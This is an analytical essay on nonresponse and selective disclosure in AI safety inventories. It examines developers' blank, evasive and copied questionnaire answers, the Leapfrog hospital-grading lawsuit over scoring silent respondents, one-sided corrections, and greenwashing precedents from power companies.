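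The researcher cannot detect the other half, because the seven answers would look the same if the true figure were 67%. Only the missing answers could show the difference. Careful analysts therefore often report a range of possible values instead of one corrected figure.

Answers about safety practices are probably not missing at random. Known characteristics, such as whether a company mainly sells to other businesses, partly explain which companies don't respond. But a company with no whistleblowing policy has an obvious reason to skip a questionnaire that is largely about whistleblowing, whatever its size or country.

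### Why a response rate says little about bias

A survey's response rate doesn't reliably show how far to trust its results. Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva tested this in *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (2008). They collected studies that had information on both respondents and nonrespondents, for example from records on everyone the researchers had tried to reach, so they could calculate the bias from nonresponse directly.

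*Response Rates and Responsive Design* (Wagner, 2017) recounts an analysis of 959 estimates from 59 surveys, which found very little correlation between a survey's response rate and the bias in its estimates. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite this result as a reason not to expect more effort to raise response rates to remove the bias by itself. *Issues Facing the Field* (Groves, Brick and colleagues, 2008) points out that the error often varies widely between estimates from the same survey. In the invented case, the error was 39 points for one question and under four for another.

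Because estimates from the same survey are not independent, Michael Brick and Roger Tourangeau later re-analysed the data behind this result with one combined score per survey. According to Wagner, their results depended somewhat on how they built that score. Surveys with low response rates may still be worse on average, but a reader of one inventory would not know which of its figures were wrong, or in which direction. Most of the 59 surveys were of people rather than companies, so although they show that a low response rate can be harmless, they don't show how harmless it is among AI developers.

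The AI Safety Index offers a small check on how silence distorts an average, because the Future of Life Institute also grades companies that don't respond. In December 2024, two of six companies responded, and their average was 0.32 points below the average for all six. In July 2026, five of nine responded, and their average was 0.56 points above the average for all nine. Responding may itself affect a company's grade, so these figures are approximate, but they show that a higher response rate doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

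### The case for counting silence against a developer

An inventory that publishes a score for every developer has to decide how to score a blank answer. The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), gave a reason to score it very low. In their argument, a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it to buyers for free. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, and the buyers know all of this.

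Suppose five developers have each measured what share of attacks their agent withstands. The results are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. Readers know the five results, but not which developer got which.

1. If nobody publishes, readers can only assume the average for each developer, which is 50%. The developers at 90% and 70% would look better if they published, so they do.
2. The three developers that are still silent average 30%. Readers lower their guess accordingly, and the developer at 50% now gains by publishing.
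3. The last two average 20%, so the developer at 30% publishes.
4. Only the developer at 10% is left, and readers can work out its result from its silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. If it works, an inventory that gives silent developers the lowest mark only records what a sensible reader would conclude anyway.

Giving silence the lowest mark also gives developers a reason to answer. If the inventory counts silence as absence, a developer gains by answering only if it has a sandbox. As more developers with sandboxes answer, those without make up a larger share of the silent ones, and the rule becomes more accurate. Filling blanks with the respondents' average discourages answers. In the invented case, it would credit each of the 15 silent developers that have no sandbox with an 86% chance of having one, so none of them would have any reason to reply.

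### Why a good developer may stay silent

Unravelling stops early if publishing harms a developer whatever its result. Robert Verrecchia showed this in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), where the harm comes from revealing something useful to competitors. Suppose publishing harms each of the five developers as much as losing 25 points in readers' opinion. The developers at 90% and 70% still publish. The one at 50% would be left with 25 points if it published and 30, the average of the last three, if it stayed silent. It therefore stays silent, and so do the two below it. Scoring all three at 10%, the lowest result, would be too low for two of them.

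Disclosing safety practices has drawbacks for AI developers. A detailed description of a sandbox may help competitors or attackers, and lawyers have to check what the company says. These drawbacks don't depend much on how good the sandbox is.

Readers may also not know whether a developer has anything to publish, which is the subject of Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of the five levels, and only one in each pair has measured its agent's resistance to attacks. The five that haven't measured it have to stay silent, and their true average is 50%. The measured developers at 30% and 10% can stay silent too, because readers can't tell them apart from the unmeasured ones. The seven silent developers then average about 41%, so the developer at 30% has no reason to publish, but those at 50% and above do.

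Dye's argument is stronger for test results than for practices. A developer may well not know how many attacks its agent would withstand, but it should know whether the agent has a stop button, even if the employee who opens the questionnaire doesn't. A developer that has never measured its agent's resistance to attacks has also skipped a safety test, and an inventory can reasonably record that as a gap if there is evidence that the test was skipped.

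Unravelling also requires sceptical readers. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender learned a number and could either show it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver had to guess it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. They became more sceptical only when they were told repeatedly what the withheld numbers had been. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses fairly accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to these predictions.

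Readers of AI inventories rarely learn later what a silent developer was doing, so they may be too generous to a developer with a blank entry. This is a good reason to make silence conspicuous. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, recommends helping customers "understand the sound of silence", which an inventory can do by stating clearly who didn't answer. Giving silent developers a low safety mark is worse, because readers can't tell it from a low mark based on evidence.

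### A zero can mean two different things

A score of zero for a silent developer can mean that the developer is not transparent or that it does not follow the practice being scored. Silence is direct evidence about transparency, but at best indirect evidence about the practice. In the invented case, it would be fair to say that all 23 silent developers are not transparent if they had also published nothing about their sandboxes. Saying that they do not use sandboxes would be true of 15 and false of eight.

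Scoring silence as zero suits a measure of disclosure, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, but not a count of practices. Even a claim about transparency can overstate what silence shows. Three companies responded to the Future of Life Institute's first questionnaire only with links to published documents, so it would have been accurate to say that they did not answer the questionnaire, but an overstatement to call them "not transparent".

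An inventory can keep most of the incentive to answer without falsely claiming that silent developers lack a practice. It can publish a disclosure score in which silence earns no points, alongside a record of practices in which silence counts as unknown. In the invented case, the record would show that six developers have a sandbox, one does not, and 23 did not say. The inventory shouldn't combine the two into a single safety grade, because readers would then interpret points lost for silence as a lack of safeguards.

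The unravelling argument doesn't justify the combined grade. It can justify lowering the estimate for a silent developer, by an amount that depends on the drawbacks of answering and on how many developers have something to report. Lowering the estimate to zero is justified only if nearly every developer with the practice would have answered.

### How the Leapfrog Group scored silent hospitals

The Leapfrog Group, an American nonprofit, also has to score organisations that don't respond, and it has far more data on hospitals than anyone has on AI companies. It gives most general hospitals in the United States a safety grade from A to F twice a year. Some of the data comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, and the rest from Leapfrog's own voluntary survey. Five Florida hospitals that had declined the survey sued over their grades, and the ruling by the U.S. District Court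 for the Southern District of Florida (2026) describes the scoring in detail.

The dispute was about four of the 22 measures: electronic prescribing, bar codes for medication, the staffing of intensive care units by specialist doctors, and hand hygiene. If a hospital skipped the survey, Leapfrog had no other data on these measures. Until 2024, it used the hospital's own recent scores or, if there were none, the average of similar hospitals for three of the four measures. Leapfrog came to think this gave an undeserved benefit to hospitals that didn't respond, and the judge, Donald Middlebrooks, called the concern understandable.

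From autumn 2024, Leapfrog gave a silent hospital without recent scores the lowest score that any participating hospital had received on each of four measures. These scores were 15, 25, 5 and 15 out of 100, for a total of 60 out of 400. No participating hospital had the lowest score on all four, and in spring 2025 participants averaged 362. The four measures also made up 31% of a silent hospital's grade instead of the usual 24%, because Leapfrog left out three other survey measures and spread their weight over the rest.

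In spring 2024, three of the five hospitals had a C and two had a D. That autumn, three had an F and two had a D. Participation in the survey was 64% in 2023 and rose from 73% to 79% after the change. Leapfrog's chief executive, Leah Binder, had written beforehand that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". The incentive apparently worked, although part of the increase seems to have come before the change. Middlebrooks found no evidence that the change had made hospitals safer.

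### The ruling and what it left open

On 6 March 2026, Middlebrooks ruled that Leapfrog's treatment of silent hospitals was unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. Much of the reasoning concerns the fact that a low score could mean either that a hospital was unsafe or that it had not completed the survey. Leapfrog's website said the grade reflected safety and not whether a hospital had completed the survey. An expert witness for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach the footnote explaining the assigned scores, and only about 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document on methods. Middlebrooks wrote that even a zero would wrongly suggest poor performance when the hospital had just not taken part.

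Patrick Romano, a member of Leapfrog's expert panel, had raised a similar point before the trial, writing that if the goal was to penalise silent hospitals, Leapfrog should do so "in a clear and unmistakable manner".

Leapfrog defended the low scores by citing nonresponse bias, arguing that hospitals decline the survey because they have poor results to hide. Judge Middlebrooks rejected this for lack of evidence, since neither Leapfrog nor its expert had analysed whether hospitals that didn't respond did worse on the measures in question. Binder had testified that the survey took two weeks of staff time, and the judge thought that burden was enough to explain why a hospital might decline.

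The judge was right that Leapfrog had to show a bias and hadn't done so. But the burden of completing the survey doesn't rule out a bias. Hospitals with too few staff to complete a survey might also have too few to run an intensive care unit well, which would bias the results even if no one was hiding anything. The evidence that the five hospitals were good was also limited. They had scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures in 2021, but that score came from their own survey answers and was three years old when the rule changed. The rest of the evidence was largely testimony from their chief executives and an internal analysis.

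The trial didn't settle whether the assigned scores had caused the bad grades either. Leapfrog's expert removed the four scores, spread their weight over the remaining data, and found that the hospitals still did badly. The hospitals' expert filled in the average for all seven missing survey measures and reached a different conclusion. Each result depended on an assumption about the missing answers. Judge Middlebrooks called the evidence inconclusive but leaned towards the hospitals because their grades had fallen after the change. Binder maintains in *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder* that the disputed scores were unlikely to have changed the overall grades.

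### Where the dispute stands

The injunction protects only the five hospitals, but Leapfrog applies one method nationwide and stopped grading all 450 hospitals that had skipped its last two surveys. It lists them as "Grade Not Assigned", according to The Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). Twenter, a reporter at Becker's Hospital Review, adds that each also carries a red "Declined to Respond" notice. The notice is accurate for every hospital that carries it and still puts some pressure on hospitals to take part.

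Leaving out the silent hospitals can also mislead readers. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that D grades fell from 224 to 55 between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, and F grades from 22 to 5. The thresholds for each grade stayed the same, according to The Leapfrog Group (2026), but the grades now describe only respondents, like the 86% in the invented case. Anyone who compares the two rounds without noticing the missing hospitals will think that bad hospitals have almost disappeared.

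Based on these figures, the old rule also seems to have been harsh without guaranteeing a failing grade. If the other hospitals' grades stayed roughly the same, about 186 of the 450 silent hospitals had a D or an F before, and the rest had a C or better. Middlebrooks had written that the weighting made a passing grade almost impossible for silent hospitals.

Leapfrog asked Judge Middlebrooks to reconsider, arguing among other things that its grades are opinions protected by the First Amendment. He refused on 17 June 2026 and postponed a dispute over $10.5 million in legal fees until the appeal is over (Twenter, 2026, *Leapfrog's bid to undo safety grade ruling rejected, $10.5M fee fight deferred*). Leapfrog filed its opening brief with the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit on 10 September (The Leapfrog Group, 2026). News organisations have backed Leapfrog on free-speech grounds,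 according to Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*.

The ruling rests on Florida law and doesn't bind anyone who grades AI companies, but the appeal still matters to them. Bannow (2026) writes in *Leapfrog Group's legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* that the case has implications for any company involved in public ratings. The Future of Life Institute is less open to the criticism made of Leapfrog, because it names the companies that didn't answer and has experts grade them on public evidence instead of assigning a fixed low score. But its overall grade still combines safety with transparency, so a reader who sees an F in a headline can't tell how much of it comes from missing information.

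On 20 November 2026, while the federal appeal was still pending, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued both Leapfrog and Binder in state court. According to *Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals* (2026), Uthmeier alleges that Binder approved the 2024 change without the expert panel's consent, about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog was heading for a shortfall of roughly $540,000. He wants an injunction, restitution and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, or $15,000 where the victims were elderly. No court has ruled on these allegations.

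## What do developers leave out when they do answer?

Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index answered its questionnaire: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. They left blank more than a quarter of the questions that applied to them, and some of their other answers omit the requested information. The Future of Life Institute printed the answers at the end of its report, so outsiders can check where the gaps are.

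### What a blank can mean

The questionnaire has 35 questions, not the 34 stated in its introduction, because the section on outside testing has seven questions rather than the six stated in its heading. Companies may skip any question, and they know that experts will read their answers before grading. If the experts grade a blank less harshly than a bad answer, a company with an embarrassing answer does better by skipping the question.

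Only the first question has "Prefer not to answer" among its printed options. Other questions may have offered it too, because the printed lists omit some options that companies chose. If they didn't, a blank could mean either that a company refused to answer or that it overlooked the question.

One question on the form is whether a company's employment or severance agreements contain clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. A company might leave it blank because it has such clauses, because its lawyers wouldn't approve an answer, or because the person filling in the form didn't know. Offering "prefer not to answer", "don't know" and "doesn't apply" under every question would distinguish some of these cases, although a company could still leave all three unticked.

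### How many answers are missing

Five companies were each asked 35 questions, and 81 of the 175 possible answers are missing. Of those 81, 44 were not needed, either because another question let the company skip them or because they were follow-ups that applied only after a particular answer. Z.ai, for instance, said it had commissioned no outside tests of its model before release, so it had no reason to answer the six questions about how such tests went.

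| Topic | Possible answers | Skipped by design | Applicable | Left blank | Share blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | 80 | 33 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Outside testing before release | 35 | 6 | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Use of models inside the company | 15 | 1 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Safety practices, frameworks and teams | 45 | 4 | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| Total | 175 | 44 | 131 | 37 | 28% |

The gaps are largest for the use of models inside the company. Each of the three questions on this topic got an answer from only two companies. They cover models that employees use before the public can, and outsiders have few other sources of information about these. Respondent fatigue doesn't explain the pattern well, because the share of blanks falls again in the last part of the questionnaire.

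Meta left at least 12 applicable questions blank, Anthropic at least five and Google DeepMind at least three, while OpenAI left two at most. These counts are less certain than the counts by topic because the institute printed some text in the wrong company's column.

The tick that marks a company as a respondent shows none of this. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reported to the experts that one company had answered "16/16 relevant questions". A figure like that for every company and topic would be easy to produce and much more informative than the tick.

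### When "no changes" refers to a refusal

Most of the questions that companies skipped with the survey's permission were skipped because of a single answer option. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both answered the opening question on whistleblowing with "No changes since last year", which let each company skip the other 15 questions on the topic.

That is a reasonable way to save a company work if it gave full answers the year before. Google's reply at least refers back to some information, since the company had cited its code of conduct in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Z.ai's reply refers back to no answer, since according to the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), the company chose "Prefer not to answer" in July 2025 and seems to have done so again that December.

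So Z.ai's refusal in 2025 became "no changes" in 2026, which a reader could easily take to mean that a policy is still in force. The institute could prevent this by printing the old answer beside the new one, or by not offering the "no changes" option to companies that refused the year before.

An earlier rule would also have avoided the problem. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) instructed companies to answer based on their current status.

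### Blanks on the awkward questions

Meta's answers on whistleblowing are very favourable where it gave them. It said its whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval, which is the best of the three options. It also ticked all five types of concern a policy might cover and all six groups it might protect.

Meta appears to have skipped the questions on anonymous reporting, disclosures to outsiders, forms of retaliation, penalties for people who retaliate, and clauses that could deter disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. An honest answer to the question about clauses would probably have hurt Meta's grade more than any other answer on the topic.

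This fits selective answering well but doesn't prove it. Meta's policy might not address some of these subjects, and its lawyers may have advised against written statements about disputed agreements. Either way, readers of the results see only the favourable half of Meta's arrangements.

The answers on outside testing have a similar gap. The institute asked each company which organisations without financial or governance ties to the company had tested its model before release. Meta's list includes Scale AI, a data company of which Meta has owned 49% since 2025. The next question was about how independent each tester is, and both Meta and Anthropic left it blank.

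OpenAI answered that question, but readers have to infer part of the answer from what it left out. It listed the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and METR, a nonprofit evaluation group, as organisations with which it has no financial ties. Three other testers, Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, appear only on its list of organisations without governance ties. That implies they have financial ties to OpenAI, though OpenAI doesn't say so or describe them. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which OpenAI had also named as testers, are on neither list.

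Google DeepMind answered more directly, saying that it pays outside testers and has measures to keep payment from depending on their conclusions. It didn't say which testers it pays.

Leaving questions unanswered can also hurt a company. Anthropic skipped at least four of the six follow-up questions on outside testing, including the one about how much access the testers had. One of the experts then criticised its "minimal external footprint". If the testers had good access, Anthropic could easily have said so.

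### Answers that avoid the question

Counting blank cells understates how much developers leave out, because a cell can contain text but no answer. The institute invites links to public documents, so companies can reasonably use them to support an answer, but some send a link instead of answering.

One question lists five measures for responding to an AI emergency, including a live drill in the past year and a tested way to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Companies only had to tick the ones they had. Anthropic chose "Other" and wrote, "Please see our RSP, Frontier Compliance Framework and transparency hub for more." (The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is its safety framework.) The questionnaire was meant to fill the gaps that desk research leaves, but a researcher who wants to know whether Anthropic held a drill has to search these documents, and still won't know if they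 don't mention one.

A company that answers with links can also appear to have changed when it hasn't. The Future of Life Institute asks whether companies have a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can, safe and under control. The institute's *Survey Responses* (2025) shows that in July 2025 OpenAI reported having an internal plan. Asked why it hadn't published the plan, OpenAI linked to a public page on its website. In July 2026 it linked to the same page, but under "publicly shared". Someone comparing only the options OpenAI ticked would conclude that it had published its plan in the meantime. The form may explain the difference, since the options printed for 2025 don't include a published plan.

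OpenAI often chooses "Other" and writes at length. The institute asked what level of safety testing companies require before many of their own employees can use a new model. The options range from no formal requirements to the same requirements as for a public release. OpenAI explained why internal use becomes riskier as models get better at hacking, and how it monitors its internal coding agents. It also said it was "accelerating work across evaluations, safeguards, and operating procedures". The reply is informative about monitoring but leaves out whether OpenAI requires any tests before internal use. OpenAI referred back to this text for the next question, on safeguards for internal use, although the text covers coding agents and not every use of a model.

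OpenAI's reply on retaliation is similar. Companies had to tick the forms of retaliation that their policy explicitly prohibits. OpenAI objected to the wording and wrote that its policy forbids retaliation, which by law can include dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. It added that the policy expressly addresses harassment. It didn't mention the other three forms on the list: exclusion from meetings, blacklisting within the industry and legal action against the whistleblower. A general ban may well cover these, but going by OpenAI's account, the policy doesn't seem to prohibit every form on the list explicitly.

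Long replies also tend to include reused text. OpenAI's answer on outside testing opens by naming several partners, including METR, that provide "an additional layer of validation for key risks". The same phrase appears in an earlier OpenAI statement about older models, in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Later in the answer, OpenAI says that METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. A researcher who read only the opening would wrongly conclude that METR had evaluated GPT-5.5.

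### Evidence about a different model

Companies sometimes answer a question about one model with evidence about another. The institute asked whether the released version of each company's latest model was the one that had gone through final safety tests. Google DeepMind said no, and chose the option saying that it had described all later changes in the model's documentation. But it then wrote that there had been very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing, and that this was "not mentioned in the model card summary for 3.1 Pro". It said that a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, met the standard, and that it considered that model its last "new" flagship.

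Google's explanation contradicts the option it chose, though to its credit, Google gave readers enough information to notice. But in the evidence that the Future of Life Institute prepared for its experts, the entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro says that Google described all further changes in the documentation. Whoever compiled the entry seems to have relied on the option Google ticked and ignored its explanation.

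The questionnaire adds to the confusion over models. It asks about each company's most capable public model but lists older ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently left over from the previous edition. OpenAI and Google sensibly answered for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a company with a better-tested older model could have used the list to justify answering for that one.

Public documents have the same weakness. An uplift trial measures whether people with access to an AI model do better at a dangerous task, such as planning the production of a virus, than people without it. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. One trial included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro describes no such trial. The institute noted the difference and reported that no company had run these trials on the flagship model being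 graded. An inventory that recorded only whether a company conducts uplift trials could have listed both Anthropic and Google as doing so.

### Missing numbers and unfinished answers

The institute asked companies with technical safety teams for each team's name, focus and approximate number of technical staff, and asked them to separate work on current products from longer-term research. Google DeepMind left the question blank. Of the four companies that answered, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on the safety of current products. OpenAI named two leaders and eight areas of work, Anthropic listed research groups with links, and Meta gave team names and a link.

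A headcount of safety staff would be one of the more useful facts in the questionnaire, because it shows how much a company spends on safety and is hard to exaggerate. Only Z.ai gave one, though its number looks the least impressive. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly employ far more safety researchers, but they may consider staffing commercially sensitive or find it hard to decide who counts. An expert who scored the answers on completeness would still have to rank Z.ai first.

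Anthropic and Meta both said that they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice. The option they chose also asks companies to state which elements are still missing and when they expect to finish them, but neither company did. Both would still count as having answered in a table of results, even though they left out what a reader would most want to know.

Boxes that a company leaves unticked are ambiguous too. OpenAI didn't tick the box for former employees in the list of people its policy protects from retaliation. When asked next what limits apply to former employees, it mentioned only that they can't use some reporting channels, such as a current HR representative. Either the policy doesn't protect former employees from retaliation and OpenAI didn't mention this, or it does and OpenAI failed to tick the box.

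### Answers that don't flatter the company

The companies did answer some awkward questions. OpenAI said that outside testers had finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many of its own employees were already using it. It also said that it hadn't fine-tuned GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become. It had run such tests on its open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and it made clear that these were different models. Z.ai acknowledged that it had commissioned no outside tests and published no safety framework.

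These replies all answer direct questions with fixed options, where a vague reply would stand out. Researchers could probably have found out about Z.ai's missing framework without asking, so the company lost little by admitting it. But if the institute had relied only on public documents, it might never have learned what OpenAI said about the timing of its tests.

### Mistakes by the people who compile the answers

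In the published answers, OpenAI's reply to the question about the tested version of its model has been replaced by Google's text about Gemini 3.1 Pro, word for word. This is almost certainly a copying error, and the experts may never have seen it. According to the evidence prepared for them, OpenAI released the version it had tested. But a researcher who turned the published table into data would record that OpenAI had modified its model after the final tests.

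A similar mistake seems to have occurred in the whistleblowing section, where a passage that begins "Meta maintains a comprehensive whistleblower and complaint policy" appears under Anthropic. Meta's column contains only "Other" and a request for details that was left blank. A reader relying on these columns would credit Anthropic with Meta's reporting procedure and think that Meta had avoided the question.

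The institute's summary also wrongly describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose whether outside tests came before or after internal use, since a second company ticked "Before".

Only a handful of the 175 cells contain errors, and these don't systematically favour any company, but with five respondents, one misplaced answer changes a percentage by 20 points. If the institute published each company's form as a separate file, as it did with Anthropic's in 2025, readers could catch such mistakes. It could also send companies the final tables before publication, since a company has a strong incentive to notice a competitor's text under its own name.

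### Selective disclosure in other inventories

The AI Agent Index shows the same preference for favourable subjects in public documents. Nine of its 30 agents have published capability scores, while five have published results from the developer's own safety tests. The gap is much wider across the whole index if the published totals count the same kind of blank, with no public information in 56% of the cells in the eight safety fields and about 8% of the cells in the other fields.

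In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and the use and effects of their models after release. Legal risk and competition explain the first two gaps better than a wish to look safe does. The third is harder to excuse, because regulators most need information on how a product affects its users, and a competitor would gain less from it. Some gaps may only mean that the index team found no information, since the team itself compiled six of the reports in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

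Researchers have studied selective disclosure for longer in environmental reporting. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou analysed data from 2004 to 2007 on 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries. They calculated the share of each company's relevant environmental impacts that it reported, first counting every impact equally and then weighting each by the damage it does. The gap between the two figures shows how far a company reports its less harmful impacts and leaves out the more harmful ones.

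If a company has ten relevant impacts and reports eight that cause only 30% of its total environmental damage, its plain score is 80% and its weighted score is 30%. Its selective disclosure is the difference, 50 percentage points. A company that reports only three of ten impacts, which together cause 30% of its damage, has a selective disclosure of zero because its two scores are equal. It reports fewer impacts than the first company but gives a less distorted picture of its damage.

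Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. This is probably because activists and journalists watch the worst polluters closely, so these companies are more likely to get caught.

If AI companies behave the same way, public attention should make the largest ones less selective over time, and smaller developers that few people watch may be the bigger problem. But they may not, because critics can often measure a polluter's emissions from outside, while nobody can check a company's employment contracts that way.

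The method is also hard to transfer because its weights come from prices. Environmental economists can put an approximate price on a tonne of sulphur dioxide, but a non-disparagement clause or a missing emergency drill has no such price. An inventory's organisers could instead ask their experts to rank the questions by importance before seeing any answers, then publish both the unweighted and the weighted share that each company answered. The ranking would be debatable, but it would stop a company from getting a good response rate by answering the easy questions.

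### Why corrections mostly go one way

Asking developers to correct their draft entries also biases the results in their favor, because a developer gains by pointing out mistakes that make it look worse than it is and has no reason to point out those that make it look better. A developer can distort the results this way without lying, just by reading less carefully once it has found the errors that hurt it.

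Suppose an inventory has 100 yes-or-no entries, and developers actually follow the practice in 50 of them. The researchers miss ten of these 50 and wrongly credit developers in five of the other 50, perhaps because they took a marketing claim at face value. Their draft counts 45 practices, five too few. If every developer replies but corrects only the mistakes that make it look worse, the researchers add the ten missing practices and keep the five false ones. The final count is 55, five too many.

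In general, if *U* entries understate and *F* entries flatter, the draft is off by *F* − *U*. When developers correct a share *c* of the understated entries and none of the flattering ones, the error becomes

*F* − (1 − *c*) × *U*

With a low response rate, one-sided corrections can make the total more accurate. If a quarter of the developers reply and their entries are typical, *c* is 0.25 and the error in the example shrinks from −5 to −2.5. But the comparison between developers becomes less accurate. Respondents appear to follow 55 practices per 100 entries and nonrespondents 45, although the two groups behave identically. Part of any gap between respondents and nonrespondents may therefore come from one-sided corrections.

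One-sided corrections can't have had a large effect on *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, because developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 agents. They could matter more in the Transparency Index, where scores rose by nearly ten points on average after companies disputed them. Scores would rise if companies corrected only the mistakes that hurt them, but also if the researchers had missed a lot of real information and made few mistakes in the companies' favour. To tell these explanations apart, readers would need to know how many corrections lowered a score. An inventory could publish that count without revealing any correspondence.

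Researchers can reduce the bias by asking each developer to confirm every practice it has been credited with, and to give a source, instead of asking only for objections. A developer that stayed silent about a false entry would then have failed to confirm it, and confirming it would mean making a false statement in writing, which is riskier than saying nothing. This would be more work for developers, so fewer would probably reply.

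If developers check the entries that understate their practices, reviewers should spend most of their time on entries that make the developers look good, because no one at the company will check those. A public form for disputing entries could also help, provided that the researchers check the submissions, because former employees, competitors and customers have fewer reasons than the developer to leave a favorable entry unchallenged.

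## Do developers overstate their safety practices?

An inventory can wrongly credit a developer with a safety practice, either because the researchers made a mistake or because the developer overstated what it does. In other industries, researchers have caught companies overstating their practices by comparing company reports with independent records. There is less evidence about AI developers. It includes broad claims, as well as promises that companies later broke or rewrote, but hardly any statements that outsiders have shown to be false.

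### What a company gains by exaggerating

Even a slight exaggeration could raise a company's grade in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI's overall score fell by only 0.03 between December 2025 and July 2026, but that lowered its grade from a C+ to a C. If the experts weighted all indicators equally, the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy could change its overall score by up to 0.18.

Outsiders can rarely check the answers. The Future of Life Institute has to take official reports on trust, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Companies seldom disclose what they spend on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model, so the institute doesn't try to assess that spending.

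A false answer is risky, though, because it is in writing, it could lead to legal claims, and many employees may know it is false. Suppose a company lacks a practice, and a clear "yes" would earn it ten points, a vague but true answer seven, and a blank zero. Lying would gain the company three points over being vague. If getting caught would lose it 100 points, lying benefits the company only when the chance of getting caught is below 3%.

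These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a company would usually prefer a generous description to a lie. They also suggest that the form of the question matters. A multiple-choice question with no "Other" box leaves no room for a vague answer, so the company has to lie, admit the weakness or leave the question blank.

Some overstatement may be unintentional. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who carry out a company's safety rules know much more about them than anyone else, including senior managers and the board. So an employee in the policy department may sincerely report that the company follows a rule its engineers have stopped following.

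### False statements, broad statements and promises

If a developer writes "our agent runs in a sandbox" and the agent has no sandbox, the statement is false. If the agent has a sandbox that is switched off by default, "our agent supports sandboxing" is true, but many readers will think customers' agents normally run in one. "We will sandbox every agent before release" is a promise, so an inventory that records it as a current practice overstates what the developer does.

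Broad statements are hard to challenge because they contain few specific claims. The Brennan Center (2025), an American policy institute, published Amazon's reply to a request for a statement on its voluntary AI commitments. The reply begins by listing eight dimensions of Amazon's approach to responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency, and nobody could prove such a list false.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, letting companies assess themselves has "a checkered track record in many industries". Power companies, chemical manufacturers and nursing homes are good examples because researchers could compare what these organizations reported or promised with data the law required.

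### Power companies that reported reductions while emissions rose

In the 1990s the US Department of Energy set up a registry where companies could voluntarily report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions. Power companies also had to give a federal regulator detailed data on the fuel they used, which shows roughly how much they emitted. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the two sources. As a group, the companies in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose, and the emissions of companies that stayed out fell.

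An earlier version of the study covered eight years of data and 550 reports. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), emissions had actually increased for 323 of the reports (59%).

Lyon accused the companies of "taking advantage of lax and inconsistent reporting rules", not of lying. They could report on the whole company or on individual projects, and measure a reduction against a past year or against a hypothetical level. For example, a power company that emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990 and 11 million ten years later could report a saving of 300,000 tonnes at one modernised plant and ignore the rest. Or it could estimate that it would otherwise have emitted 12 million tonnes, and report a reduction of one million.

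The department's checks could not catch selective reporting. GAO's *Department of Energy*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes how officials checked the arithmetic and consistency of companies' reports and made each company certify that its data were accurate. A report on one well-chosen plant would pass all of these checks. Asking AI developers to confirm their entries in writing has the same weakness, since a developer can truthfully confirm a misleading entry. The department later required participants to report company-wide reductions. An inventory can do something similar by naming the product each question is about.

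Joining the registry probably didn't cause the rise in emissions. The participants were large companies with growing demand, and Kim and Lyon found that joining had no significant effect on changes in their carbon intensity. But anyone who used the registry to find cleaner companies would have picked the wrong group.

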